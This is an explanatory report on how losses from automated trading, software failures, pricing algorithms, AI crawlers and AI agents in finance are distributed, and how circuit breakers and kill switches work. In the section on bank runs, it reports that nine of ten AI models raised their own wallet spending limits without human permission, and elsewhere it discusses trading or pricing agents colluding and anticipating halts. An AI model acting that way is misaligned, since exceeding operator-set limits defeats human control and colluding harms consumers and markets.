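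Knight unintentionally ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some shares and owing about $3.2 billion of others. The episode cost it more than $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted. Most of this loss fell on Knight without a lawsuit, because its program had bought high and sold low, the exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, and the firms on the other side of the remaining trades kept their gains. Within days, a group of investors put in $400 million in return for roughly 70% of the company, so the earlier shareholders bore most of the loss. The SEC also fined Knight $12 million under a rule on risk controls for automated orders, which was still a proposal when Schapiro described it in 2010.

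Knight could pay because it had enough capital and found new investors quickly. A smaller firm that made the same mistake might have run out of capital, and its creditors would then have borne the rest of the loss.

A Citigroup trader's mistake in May 2022 harmed people outside the bank. The trader, who worked in London, meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units, creating an order worth $444 billion. According to UK regulators in 2024, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it but let $189 billion through to a program that would sell the shares over the rest of the day. The trader had overridden a pop-up warning that listed hundreds of alerts but showed only the first few without scrolling. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Fewer buyers than usual were active because it was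 a public holiday in Britain, and Swedish shares briefly fell by about 8%.

The regulators blamed Citigroup's controls, which should have blocked the whole order, and found no chain of reactions. The bank lost roughly $50 million on the trades. Two UK regulators fined it a total of about £62 million, and Germany's regulator fined it about €13 million. The fines went to public funds, so investors who had sold during the dip, for instance through stop-loss orders, got nothing from them. The Stockholm exchange also let the trades stand.

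### A faulty update and its bill

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers. The update relied on 21 inputs, but the software already on the machines supplied only 20. When the software looked for the missing input, it read memory it should not have and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million computers had failed, by Microsoft's estimate, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. In its own review, CrowdStrike found that its checks had missed the mismatch and that it had sent the update to all customers at once instead of in stages.

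Parametrix, an insurance analytics firm, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of that, partly because many policies had high deductibles or low limits. By these figures, the companies bore between $4.3 billion and $4.9 billion. Their insurers paid the rest and will probably recover some of it through higher premiums. The total is a model's estimate that excludes smaller firms, other countries and most losses to the companies' customers.

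CrowdStrike covered little of the losses, though it offered customers extra products and more flexible terms. Its standard contract limits what it owes a customer to roughly the fees that customer has paid. For Delta Air Lines, CrowdStrike's lawyers put the limit in the single-digit millions. Delta says the failure forced it to cancel about 7,000 flights over five days and cost it around $500 million, including what it spent on stranded passengers. With a $5 million limit, Delta would recover at most 1% of that.

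Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024. In May 2025 a judge allowed it to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, without deciding whether they were true. The gross negligence claim could defeat the contract's limit on liability. The trespass claim rests on Delta's statement that it had switched off automatic updates. CrowdStrike says that other airlines recovered much faster and that Delta's own systems were to blame for the delay. Parties can therefore agree on who sent a faulty update and still disagree about how much of the loss it caused.

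CrowdStrike could have reduced the damage by sending the update to a few customers first. But slower updates give attackers more time. Breeden warns that attackers can study a released patch to find the flaw it repairs, then attack anyone who has not yet installed it. As AI finds more flaws, suppliers and their customers have more patches to install and less time to test them.

Hurried patching could also cause several separate failures at once. Suppose an airline, a bank and a government office each install urgent patches in the same week, and each patch breaks something different. Customers would bear the first losses, and anyone seeking compensation would have to pursue a different organisation for each failure.

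### Where the losses ended up

Knight was plainly at fault for its losses and bore most of them. In the 2010 crash, many actions combined to cause the losses, and most stayed with those who first incurred them. Many programs' actions also combined in the forced sales of cryptocurrency in October 2025. CrowdStrike, like Knight, was plainly at fault, but its customers bore most of the loss from its update.

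The outcomes differed because the errors first hurt different parties. Knight made bad trades with its own money, so it bore the loss without a court ordering it to. CrowdStrike's error stopped other companies' computers, and those companies would have needed a contract or a judgment to recover their losses. The contracts, which CrowdStrike had drafted, mostly prevented this. Citigroup bore its own trading loss and was also fined, but the fines did not repay the investors it had hurt.

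Losses caused by AI agents would probably be divided in the same way. An operator whose agent overpays with the operator's own money bears the loss, as Knight did, and has a strong reason to be careful next time. If a developer ships a faulty model update, its liability will depend heavily on terms of service it wrote itself. If thousands of properly working agents sell at once, most of those who lose money will be in the same position as the stop-loss investors of 2010.

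People remember these few cases because the damage was large or strange. The cases can't show how often such events happen or how much each precaution is worth. Above all, they can't show how often somebody prevents a crash, because a prevented crash rarely leaves a public record. Citigroup's controls stopped $255 billion of its mistaken order, and the public knows this only because the rest got through. Sarao's program ran thousands of times without a crash, and nobody knows how close the market came to one on those days. The loss totals are also hard to compare. Schapiro's $200 million depends on an assumed discount and Parametrix's $5.4 billion on a model, so comparing them doesn't help much in judging whether trading crashes or software failures cost more.

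Agents built on language models caused none of these events. Knight's program and the mutual fund's followed fixed rules that investigators could read, yet investigators still took almost five months to explain 20 minutes of trading in 2010. An agent's decision to sell may depend on its instructions, its model and the news it read that minute. Identical copies of an agent can also reach different decisions, as the DeepSeek agents did in the European Central Bank's experiment. Unless operators keep detailed logs, investigators may be less able to separate one firm's fault from the combined effect of many agents, and more of the losses would then stay with whoever first incurred them.

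## Measurements of live markets, shared networks and agents in use

Trading and pricing software also costs other people money on days without a crash. The extra cost per purchase is usually too small to notice, but economists can measure it across many purchases.

### Petrol and rent

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to the competition authority within minutes. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu used these reports to study pricing software, which became widely available in 2017. Their working paper appeared in 2020, and the Journal of Political Economy published a revised version in 2024. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations whose behaviour had changed abruptly. They tracked how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted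 a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed abruptly at about the same time.

In the 2020 version, adopters' margins (roughly, the pump price minus taxes and the wholesale cost of the fuel) rose by about 9% on average, but only where a station had competitors nearby. In areas with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. For a station that normally keeps 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise is about 2.2 cents a litre, or €1.12 on a 50-litre tank.

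Better demand estimation is an unlikely explanation for the higher margins, because it should also have helped stations with no competitors and stations that adopted the software alone. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted. That delay would be expected if the programs had to learn that undercutting is unprofitable, as the simulated pricing agents did.

The main difficulty is that stations choose when to buy the software. An owner who expects competition to ease might buy it and raise prices in the same month. To address this, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from how many other stations of the same brand had adopted, since a head office is unlikely to choose software because of conditions on one street. This helps a good deal, but a head office may change its pricing policy in the same year as its software.

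There is also some data on compensation for tenants who say they overpaid rent. RealPage, a US company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Tenants, and later the US Justice Department, alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their rents and vacancies, and that its software used the data to push up the rents they all charged. RealPage denied this and said that landlords were free to reject its recommendations. By October 2025, 26 defendants had agreed to pay tenants about $141.8 million, including $50 million from Greystar, the largest US apartment manager.

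In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement under which RealPage would pay nothing and admit no wrongdoing. The company would have to stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, train its models only on data at least a year old, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that pricing software cost tenants an average of $70 a month in the buildings that used it, or $3.8 billion in 2023. That implies about 4.5 million homes. Divided among that many homes, the settlements come to about $31 per home before lawyers' fees, compared with an estimated overpayment of $840 per home in one year. The comparison is rough because the settlements cover different tenants and years from the estimate. The estimate is also uncertain, and the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim put the extra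 cost at $25 a month. Even by that figure, tenants would recover only about a tenth of one year's overpayment.

The tenants could point to a company that had received data from all the landlords. When two petrol stations' programs only watch each other's posted prices, there is no such evidence of an agreement, so drivers may have nobody to sue. If sellers use agents built on language models, their customers would have a case like the tenants' if one supplier pools the sellers' private data, but would be in the drivers' position if each seller runs its own agent, as in the simulated markets.

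### The cost of being slower

Share dealers lose money when other traders react to news before they do, and they pass some of the loss on. Suppose a dealer is offering to sell a share at £10.00 when news arrives that makes it worth £10.01. The dealer tries to cancel the offer while other traders try to accept it. If one of them accepts before the dealer cancels, the dealer loses a penny a share. Dealers expect some of these losses, so they set slightly worse prices for everyone.

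Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill measured such races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2022). Ordinary market data record only successful orders, so they omit the losers of a race. The economists used nine weeks of London Stock Exchange records from 2015 that included every failed attempt to buy, sell or cancel. For a typical large company's shares, they found about one race a minute, most often lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about a fifth of all trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

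A single race was worth very little, but together the races cost investors about 42 pence for every £10,000 of shares traded. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in races across the world's stock markets, and that eliminating races would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17%.

Some of this money pays for faster cables and radio links. Each firm gains from them by becoming faster than its rivals, so the firms together gain almost nothing. These firms overspend on speed for much the same reason that operators in the economic models underspend on stability.

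Trading programs have also saved other investors money. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began updating its published prices automatically, one group of shares at a time. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) used this gradual change to separate the effect of automated trading from other changes in the market. Automated trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, especially for large companies.

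These results are compatible. Hendershott and colleagues compared a market with more automation to one with less, while Aquilina and colleagues compared an automated market to the same market without races. Investors can pay less than they did when people set prices by hand and still pay more than they would without races. Neither study settles whether fast traders keep buying in a crash, and many firms withdrew during the crash of May 2010.

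Language models are far too slow for races this short, but they can read a company's announcement faster than a person can. Similar races could develop over news, and human traders and operators of slower agents would lose them.

### Who pays for AI traffic

Many of the websites that AI systems rely on charge nothing for access. Programs called crawlers copy their pages to train models, and agents fetch pages to answer a question or finish a task. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth used to download images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. It attributed most of the growth to crawlers collecting material for AI models.

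Bots accounted for about 35% of Wikimedia's page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers, while requests for other pages go to its main data centres, which costs more. Human readers tend to request popular pages, but crawlers request less popular ones as well. By these figures, a bot's page view produces on average about 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as a person's.

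Crawlers also use up spare capacity. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, so many people watched a recording of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan that Wikimedia's network traffic doubled. For about an hour, some of its connections were full and pages loaded slowly for some readers. Wikimedia keeps spare capacity for such surges, but crawlers were already using part of it, so their operators helped cause the delays that readers experienced.

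Donors pay most of Wikimedia's bills. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that page views by people had fallen by about 8% in a year, and it attributed part of the fall to search engines and chatbots that answer questions directly. People who don't visit the site are less likely to see its fundraising appeals, so the companies that run these services may be reducing Wikimedia's income as well as raising its costs.

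For small open-source projects, the largest burden is often the time someone spends fending off crawlers. Drew DeVault, who founded the code-hosting service SourceHut, wrote in a March 2025 post, *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, that this was taking between 20% and 100% of his time in any given week. Few projects have published what crawlers cost them, but Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, reported that a single crawler downloaded 73 terabytes of its files in May 2024, at a cost of more than $5,000.

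Some projects have found ways to shift part of the burden back to crawlers. GNOME, the free desktop project, put a program called Anubis in front of its code-hosting site. Anubis makes each visitor's computer solve a small puzzle before it can load a page. Only 3% of 81,000 requests in two and a half hours got through, which suggests that bots had sent nearly all the rest. A one-second puzzle barely delays one reader, but a crawler that had to solve ten million of them would need 116 days of computing time. Readers still have to wait slightly longer and use a little more battery power.

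A few of the heaviest users of Wikimedia's content pay for it. Wikimedia sells companies a fast, well-organised feed, and by January 2026 its customers included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity. The service took in roughly $8 million in the year to June 2025, a few per cent of the Wikimedia Foundation's income. Companies buy the feed because it is more convenient than crawling, which they can still do for free.

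Other schemes charge for each visit. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, began testing a system that lets sites set a price per request and block crawlers that don't pay. Agents can also pay small sums themselves. According to WCBM's *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* (2026), AI bots have made more than 138 million transactions through x402, a payment system from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. That number doesn't show how much money changed hands. At one cent each, the total would be about $1.4 million, and it would go to the sellers, who may not be the sites that carry the load.

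Harm from traffic is easier to measure than harm from trading because a server can log every request, but its operator often can't tell from the logs who is responsible. DeVault described crawlers that used tens of thousands of mostly residential internet addresses and sent no more than one request from each, which left him with nobody to bill.

### How far agents have reached in finance

Banks and trading firms have so far given AI agents little freedom to move money. The best evidence comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms behave. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about agents.

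| What the agents may do | Share of the 105 firms | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Act within preset rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act, with human approval for some actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% | 2 |

One firm can use several kinds of agent, so the shares overlap. The most common agents help with office work and coding. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to use them in the next year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

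The 2% figure represents about two of the 105 firms that took part. Even if those firms had been a random sample, the true share could have been anywhere from well under 1% to about 7%. The results cover only the participating firms, as the regulators point out, and they rely on the firms' own descriptions of themselves. The survey also counts every firm equally, whatever its size. Two small lenders with highly autonomous agents would produce the same percentage as two of the country's biggest banks, though they would matter much less.

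The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, reported in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is about 58% of all the firms. Different definitions of autonomy probably explain most of the large gap between this figure and the British survey's. If acting within preset rules counts as autonomy, the British figure is at least 46%.

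Firms may also overstate how mature their use of AI is. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 53% of the industry respondents spent less than $100,000 a year on AI, yet reported high maturity in generative and agentic AI. Many firms would pay one experienced engineer more than that, so some of this maturity probably consists of subscriptions to other companies' products. A global survey described by the law firm Burges Salmon in *An eye on AI in financial services* found that over half of financial firms were experimenting with agents, but only about 21% had got past the pilot stage.

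The British survey gives more reason to worry that firms depend on the same suppliers. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly important, up from 35% two years earlier. Three companies accounted for 79% of the reported cloud and computing relationships. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of respondents said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. A faulty update could therefore affect many firms that had never checked the component.

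Even so, the relationships counted in the 79% may not be equally important. One may support a bank's payments and another a team's meeting notes, so the failure of those three companies wouldn't necessarily stop 79% of important work. The survey also doesn't directly measure any shortfall in safety spending. About half the firms reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems. The free-rider models would predict this, but it would also be sensible if the other half used AI only for low-risk work.

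The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes AI agents as increasingly sophisticated and says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control agents, both singly and in groups. It also finds that common technologies and providers are tying financial firms more closely together. The report sets out the views of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee thinks agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each one does exactly what its operator intended. Two weeks before the report, committee member Jonathan Hall warned that trading agents might collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, as Jakubowski reports in *Bank of England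 warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026).

The committee still considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions to be limited. It wants safeguards to increase as firms give agents more authority, and it sees the question of who should compensate whom for an agent's transactions as unresolved. The Bank has also contributed to the international Financial Stability Board's list of 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, which cover management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. These practices mostly deal with a firm's own systems, whereas the committee is concerned about agents that work properly individually.

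### Would agents start a bank run?

In a speech on 16 November 2026, the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that AI agents could cause bank "runs that unfold in minutes" by moving customers' money as soon as they notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble at a bank (Barr, *some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Banks and regulators would then have too little time to respond. Barr also expected traders who rely on a few similar models to react to news in similar ways, though he said generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026).

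Six weeks earlier, Crosman (2026) had reported a calmer view in the trade newspaper American Banker, in an article titled *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*. In this view, technical hurdles and customers' inertia make it unlikely that an agent will move all consumers' deposits out of their banks any time soon.

Both views could be right, because a bank can fail long before all its consumers leave. Most ordinary savers have insured accounts and little reason to run, whereas nearly all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were above the US deposit insurance limit. Businesses with large uninsured balances are more important to monitor, and there are far fewer of them than ordinary savers.

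The invented bank illustrates the difference. It has $1 billion in deposits and fails if more than $300 million leaves quickly. Suppose that only 5% of its 1,000 customers have agents that can move money without asking. If every customer has $1 million, those agents can withdraw $50 million and the bank survives. If the 50 customers with agents are large firms with $7 million each, their agents can withdraw $350 million and the bank fails, even though the other 95% of customers have done nothing. A survey that counts customers with agents would produce the same figure, 5%, in both cases.

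Customers' inertia may not last either. A business that keeps $1 million in an account paying 1%, when it could get 4% elsewhere, gives up $30,000 a year. Many businesses put up with this because comparing banks and opening accounts is tedious, and agents could take over much of that work. Krogstrup and colleagues suggested in 2024 that identity checks might not stop an AI tool from opening accounts for a customer who had uploaded the necessary documents. They also expected personal relationships with banks, and the loyalty they create, to matter less as banking moved online. Customers' reluctance to move currently makes banks more stable, and customers pay for that stability by earning less interest.

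The technical hurdles are partly under the banks' control. Some financial institutions have restricted other companies' agents from entering customers' accounts, according to Business Quarter. This protects the banks but deprives customers of a useful service. Operators can also limit how much money an agent may move, but this works only if agents cannot get around the limits. WCBM reports that nine out of ten AI models were able to raise their own spending limits on cryptocurrency wallets from the company Circle without human permission.

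Barr said that major banks have found agents trying to act in retail customers' accounts, which is the only part of the warning that describes something already happening. The banks could not verify that the agents were genuine, that customers had consented, or that the actions matched their instructions. Barr did not name the banks or say how often this had happened. An agent whose permission a bank can't check may belong to a thief, or to a customer who gave it a password and told it to pay a bill. Pape reports in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (2026) that two industry leaders told a conference in June that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer. These reports support the claim that banks can't tell whose agents they are dealing with, but they are weak evidence about runs.

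Central bankers' warnings also come without probabilities. Barr and the Financial Policy Committee see information from the banks they supervise, so their judgement deserves weight, but they are expected to raise risks early and get little blame for a run that never comes. Opinion surveys have a similar weakness. In the British survey, 57% of respondents rated the current risk of large-scale AI-related cyber attacks as high or severe, and 80% did so for the next one to three years. These answers show that firms are worried, but not how likely an attack is or whether the firms would pay anything to prevent one.

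A more useful measurement would be the share of each bank's uninsured deposits that agents can move without approval, and how quickly that money could leave. Banks could report both to their supervisors if they could recognise the agents.

Preparing for faster withdrawals would cost money long before any run. If the invented bank kept $300 million in cash instead of $100 million, it could survive losing $500 million in deposits instead of $300 million. If cash earns two percentage points less than loans and bonds, the extra $200 million costs $4 million a year. If the bank passed this on to its depositors, their interest rate would fall by 0.4 percentage points. Agents that search for the best rate would then move deposits to a bank with less cash, unless their operators had told them that safety was worth the difference, which customers with insured deposits have little reason to do.

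## Evidence on circuit breakers and kill switches

A circuit breaker costs little until it stops trading, and then the cost falls on whoever needed to trade at that moment. Keeping extra cash, by contrast, costs a bank money every day.

Some controls stop a whole market, and others stop one share, one order or one firm. The table takes its market-wide thresholds from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which US exchanges wrote with advice from trading firms. The exchanges adopted these thresholds in 2012 because the market had fallen about 9% in the 2010 crash without reaching the old 10% threshold.

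| Control | What sets it off | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| US market-wide halt, levels 1 and 2 | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% from the previous close, before 3:25 p.m. | All shares and share options, for 15 minutes |
| US market-wide halt, level 3 | The S&P 500 falls 20% | All shares and share options, for the rest of the day |
| US price band on one share | Quotes stay outside a band around the share's recent average price for 15 seconds | That share, for five minutes |
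| Order limit | An order is too large or too far from the market price | That order |
| Kill switch | A firm or exchange decides to act, or a firm breaches a preset limit | One firm's programs and unfilled orders |

EU law requires exchanges to be able to reject oversized orders and to pause or limit trading after a sharp price move, but exchanges choose their own thresholds. Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020) report in *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, a study for the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), that the price bands for single shares are usually 5% to 20% wide on each side.

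There is less public evidence on kill switches than on trading halts, because firms rarely announce that they have used one. Stopping Knight Capital's faulty program after five minutes instead of 45 might have limited its loss to around $50 million. But a firm that stops its programs also stops buying, as many did during the 2010 crash. A kill switch can therefore protect the firm that uses it while harming everyone who still has to trade.

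### One halt, step by step

US market-wide circuit breakers have halted trading on only five days since exchanges introduced them in 1988. The first was in October 1997, and the other four were in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread.

On 18 March 2020, shares began falling around 10:45 a.m. A shared data system was comparing the S&P 500 with the three thresholds every second. As the index approached the first, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators. The index's decline passed 7% at 12:56:17, and the system sent a message that stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 types of option. The futures exchange had no automatic link to the system, so its staff heard about the halt on the call and stopped trading manually about a minute later.

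During the halt, investors could still enter and cancel orders on most exchanges. Auctions began at 1:11:17, and each exchange looked for a price at which the waiting buyers and sellers could trade. The index then fell further, to 9.8% below the previous close, but recovered to end the day down 5.2%.

An investor with $100,000 in an index fund at the previous close would have had $93,000 when trading stopped, about $90,200 at the day's lowest point and $94,800 at the end of the day. The halt gave the investor time to think but did not prevent a further fall.

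The halts also didn't bind everyone equally. Over the four days in March, exchanges cancelled about 5,000 options trades made after the halts began. Traders also exchanged about 4,400 futures contracts in the minute before the futures exchange stopped, and those trades stood. Anyone quick enough to sell futures then could get out of the market when shareholders couldn't.

### Do halts calm markets?

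The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group concluded that the March 2020 halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Price swings did subside after trading resumed, but three of the four halts began within six minutes of the market opening, when prices are usually most volatile. Halts also start when prices are moving unusually fast, so the next half hour will probably look calmer with or without a halt. In addition, the exchanges were evaluating their own rule.

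Guillaumie and colleagues found 8,896 halts in individual shares and funds on European exchanges between April and December 2016, and compared the ten minutes before and after about half of them. Prices varied less after the halts, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened. In the first two minutes after a halt, the wider gap added about €3.40 to the cost of buying and reselling €10,000 of shares. On the day after Britain voted to leave the EU, the gap narrowed after halts, perhaps because it had been so wide before them. Many exchanges kept their thresholds secret, so the researchers could not compare the halts with price moves that almost triggered one.

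Studies with better comparisons have reached different conclusions. *How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) compares pauses in Nasdaq shares with similar price moves from before the pause rule existed. Prices became more informative during the pauses, but afterwards they were more volatile and the shares were harder to trade.

Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, found the opposite in Tokyo, using data on 500 large companies from 2014 to 2021. The Tokyo exchange sets its price limits in yen rather than percentages. If the limit is 30 yen, a 1,000-yen share can move 3% before a pause, but a 1,490-yen share can move only about 2%. The same news can therefore pause trading in one share but not another, for a reason that has little to do with their risk. They used this difference to estimate the pauses' effects, and found that pauses reduced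 volatility and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices.

On 13 March 2020, the orders waiting at the opening would have priced Toyota shares at 5,850 yen, below the limit. The exchange delayed the opening, and new buyers had raised the price to 5,926 yen by the time trading began nine minutes later.

Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the rules. A US pause lasts a fixed five minutes, while a Tokyo pause can end as soon as enough opposing orders arrive. The studies also measure different effects. All the Tokyo shares were subject to the rule, so Kasahara and Yamada's method can't detect harm caused by traders expecting a pause. Hautsch and Horvath found that the US rule's mere existence changed how traders behaved.

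Briefly pausing trading in a single share probably helps when willing buyers exist and need a few minutes to respond. But in Tokyo, pauses helped less with volatile shares that had recently lost value, especially when the whole market was falling, which is when protection against a crash would matter most.

### The rush to sell before a halt

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index moved 5% from the previous close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. The index fell through both thresholds on the first trading day, 4 January. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) reports that the index took seven minutes to reach the 7% threshold after the 15-minute halt. On 7 January it took one minute, according to the German broadcaster DW, and the market closed for the day within half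 an hour of opening.

The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Its spokesman said the circuit breaker was not the main reason for the slump, but that "the negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect" (Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016)).

The United States had already abandoned thresholds much like these. In October 1997 trading there stopped for 30 minutes after the market fell about 4.5%, then resumed, and ended early when the day's fall reached about 7%. Officials concluded that the thresholds were too low and too close together, and that this might have added to the selling between the two halts. Analysts made the same criticism of China's rule.

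An approaching trading halt can encourage selling because investors won't be able to sell once it starts. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose an index is down 6% and trading will stop for the day at 7%. An investor has bought $200,000 of shares, half of it with borrowed money, and would normally sell some if the news got worse, but she can't do that during a halt. If the shares reopen 20% lower, she loses $40,000, or 40% of her own money, so she sells some now. Her sale moves the index closer to 7%, which gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell.

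In Chen, Petukhov and Wang's model, an optimist and a pessimist trade shares. Without a halt, the price is a kind of average of their valuations, weighted by their wealth. If the optimist owns two-thirds of the wealth and values a share at 96, while the pessimist values it at 93, the price is about 95. But an optimist who may be unable to sell won't hold shares bought with borrowed money when the market closes. The pessimist must then be willing to hold the rest, so the price falls to 93. If the halt begins at 93, it closes a market where the price would otherwise have been about 95.

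A regulator who looks only at price records from before the rule will underestimate how often trading will halt, and may set the threshold too tight. The published version by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) adds that halts can make investors better off overall if much of the trading is irrational speculation.

The US evidence on the magnet effect is mixed. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes the team's analysis of S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Trading and volatility rose at an accelerating rate as the market approached a threshold. This fits the model, but markets get close to a threshold only on very bad days, when trading and volatility would probably rise anyway.

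The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at the 7% or 13% thresholds. On 11 March 2020 the S&P 500 was down 6.1% at its lowest, short of 7%. On 16 March, after a halt, it fell 12.2%, short of 13%. The WFE, the exchanges' trade association, likewise found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts.

Four days are too few to settle the question, and the US and Chinese experiences may be compatible, because getting caught in a 15-minute halt costs traders much less than getting caught until the next day. In the US, a 20% fall in the index closes the market for the day. Nobody knows how traders would behave near that threshold, because the index has never come close to it under the current rules.

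### Who pays for a halt

A trading halt first harms people who need cash. Someone selling shares to complete a house purchase doesn't benefit from a calmer market if the money arrives late. Investors who borrowed to buy shares may also have to sell other assets, which can spread the fall to a market that is still open.

Hedged investors can lose too. Suppose a fund owns $10 million of shares and has sold $10 million of futures as a hedge. Trading in the shares stops, but the futures keep trading and rise 5%. The fund now owes the futures exchange $500,000 in cash. Its shares have presumably gained as much, but it can't sell them to raise the money. In a 2016 survey that Guillaumie and colleagues cite, only six of 15 exchanges with both share and derivatives markets coordinated halts across the two markets.

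Exchanges lose fees when trading halts. If an exchange earns $1 million in fees over a trading day of six and a half hours, a 15-minute halt interrupts about $38,000 of that income. The exchange recovers most of that if the whole market stops and people trade later. If it stops alone, its customers can take their orders and fees to a competitor.

In the European data, when a smaller exchange paused trading in a share, new orders for it on the main exchange rose by 28%, then fell by about half once the smaller one reopened. Prices on the main exchange changed little. When the main exchange paused, the smaller ones stayed open, but traders there cancelled orders more than twice as fast as they placed new ones, and the gap between buying and selling prices grew from 0.4% to 1.1%. A person who sold €10,000 of shares there would have received about €55 less than at the midpoint price, compared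 with €20 less before the pause.

A small exchange that halts trading alone therefore mostly moves the selling elsewhere and loses business. As in the free-rider models, it has a reason to set loose thresholds and let other exchanges halt instead. Seven years after the 2016 data, ESMA still found that exchanges' settings differed significantly, even for the same instruments (Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA publishes supervisory briefing on the calibration of circuit breakers* (2023)). Common thresholds would remove the advantage of being the last exchange to halt.

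### Guardrails against faulty AI models

In June 2026, Breeden proposed exploring whether markets need guardrails that could slow or halt all trading if faulty AI models caused a "market meltdown". Seers, reporting for Reuters, saw this as a possible shift from the Bank of England's long-held view that existing rules were enough. The proposal is still a research question, to be explored through simulations such as Project Logos.

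The proposal doesn't specify a trigger. A fall in prices is easy to measure, but either faulty models or bad news can cause one. In March 2020 the bad news was real, and Hui Chen, an economist who helped develop the magnet-effect model, told Vereckey that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. Chen suggests that regulators look for direct signs of disorderly trading as well as price falls. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* similarly finds, in a theoretical model, that a halt triggered by volatility weakens the magnet effect.

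A trigger designed to detect faulty models would raise false alarms. Suppose a monitoring system catches every real fault but also raises a false alarm on 1% of days. If there are 250 trading days a year and one real fault every ten years, the system would halt the market about 26 times in a decade, and about 25 of those halts would be false alarms. All of them would hurt people who needed to sell.

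Switching off only the agents that use the suspect model would be less disruptive, but it could make the fall worse. Suppose investors want to sell 100 shares a minute and buy 60. If the suspect agents account for 60 of the sales and 10 of the purchases, stopping them leaves 40 sales and 50 purchases. If they account for 20 sales and 40 purchases, stopping them leaves 80 sales and 20 purchases. Whoever operates the switch would need to determine within minutes, across every exchange, which case applies.

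Agents could also learn to anticipate the trigger. Market-wide halts are too rare for an agent to learn about them by trial and error in live trading. But an agent built on a language model can read the published rule, and an operator can train other agents in a simulated market with frequent halts. If many agents decided to sell once the market had fallen 6.5%, the magnet effect might be stronger and faster than it is among people.

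Hiding the trigger or choosing it at random would make it harder to sell just before a halt. Guillaumie and colleagues found that only about half of the European exchanges they examined disclosed their thresholds, and they found no clear evidence on whether disclosure helps or harms stability. With a hidden threshold, cautious agents might sell earlier. Firms that normally buy in a falling market might also hold back if they couldn't tell when they would be able to sell again.

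A pause may achieve less among agents. The Tokyo pauses worked because other traders saw a low price and placed orders to buy. If the potential buyers use the same model as the sellers, they may share the sellers' opinion even after a pause. The pause may still give operators time to check their agents, so the right length could depend on how fast people can investigate rather than how fast agents can trade.

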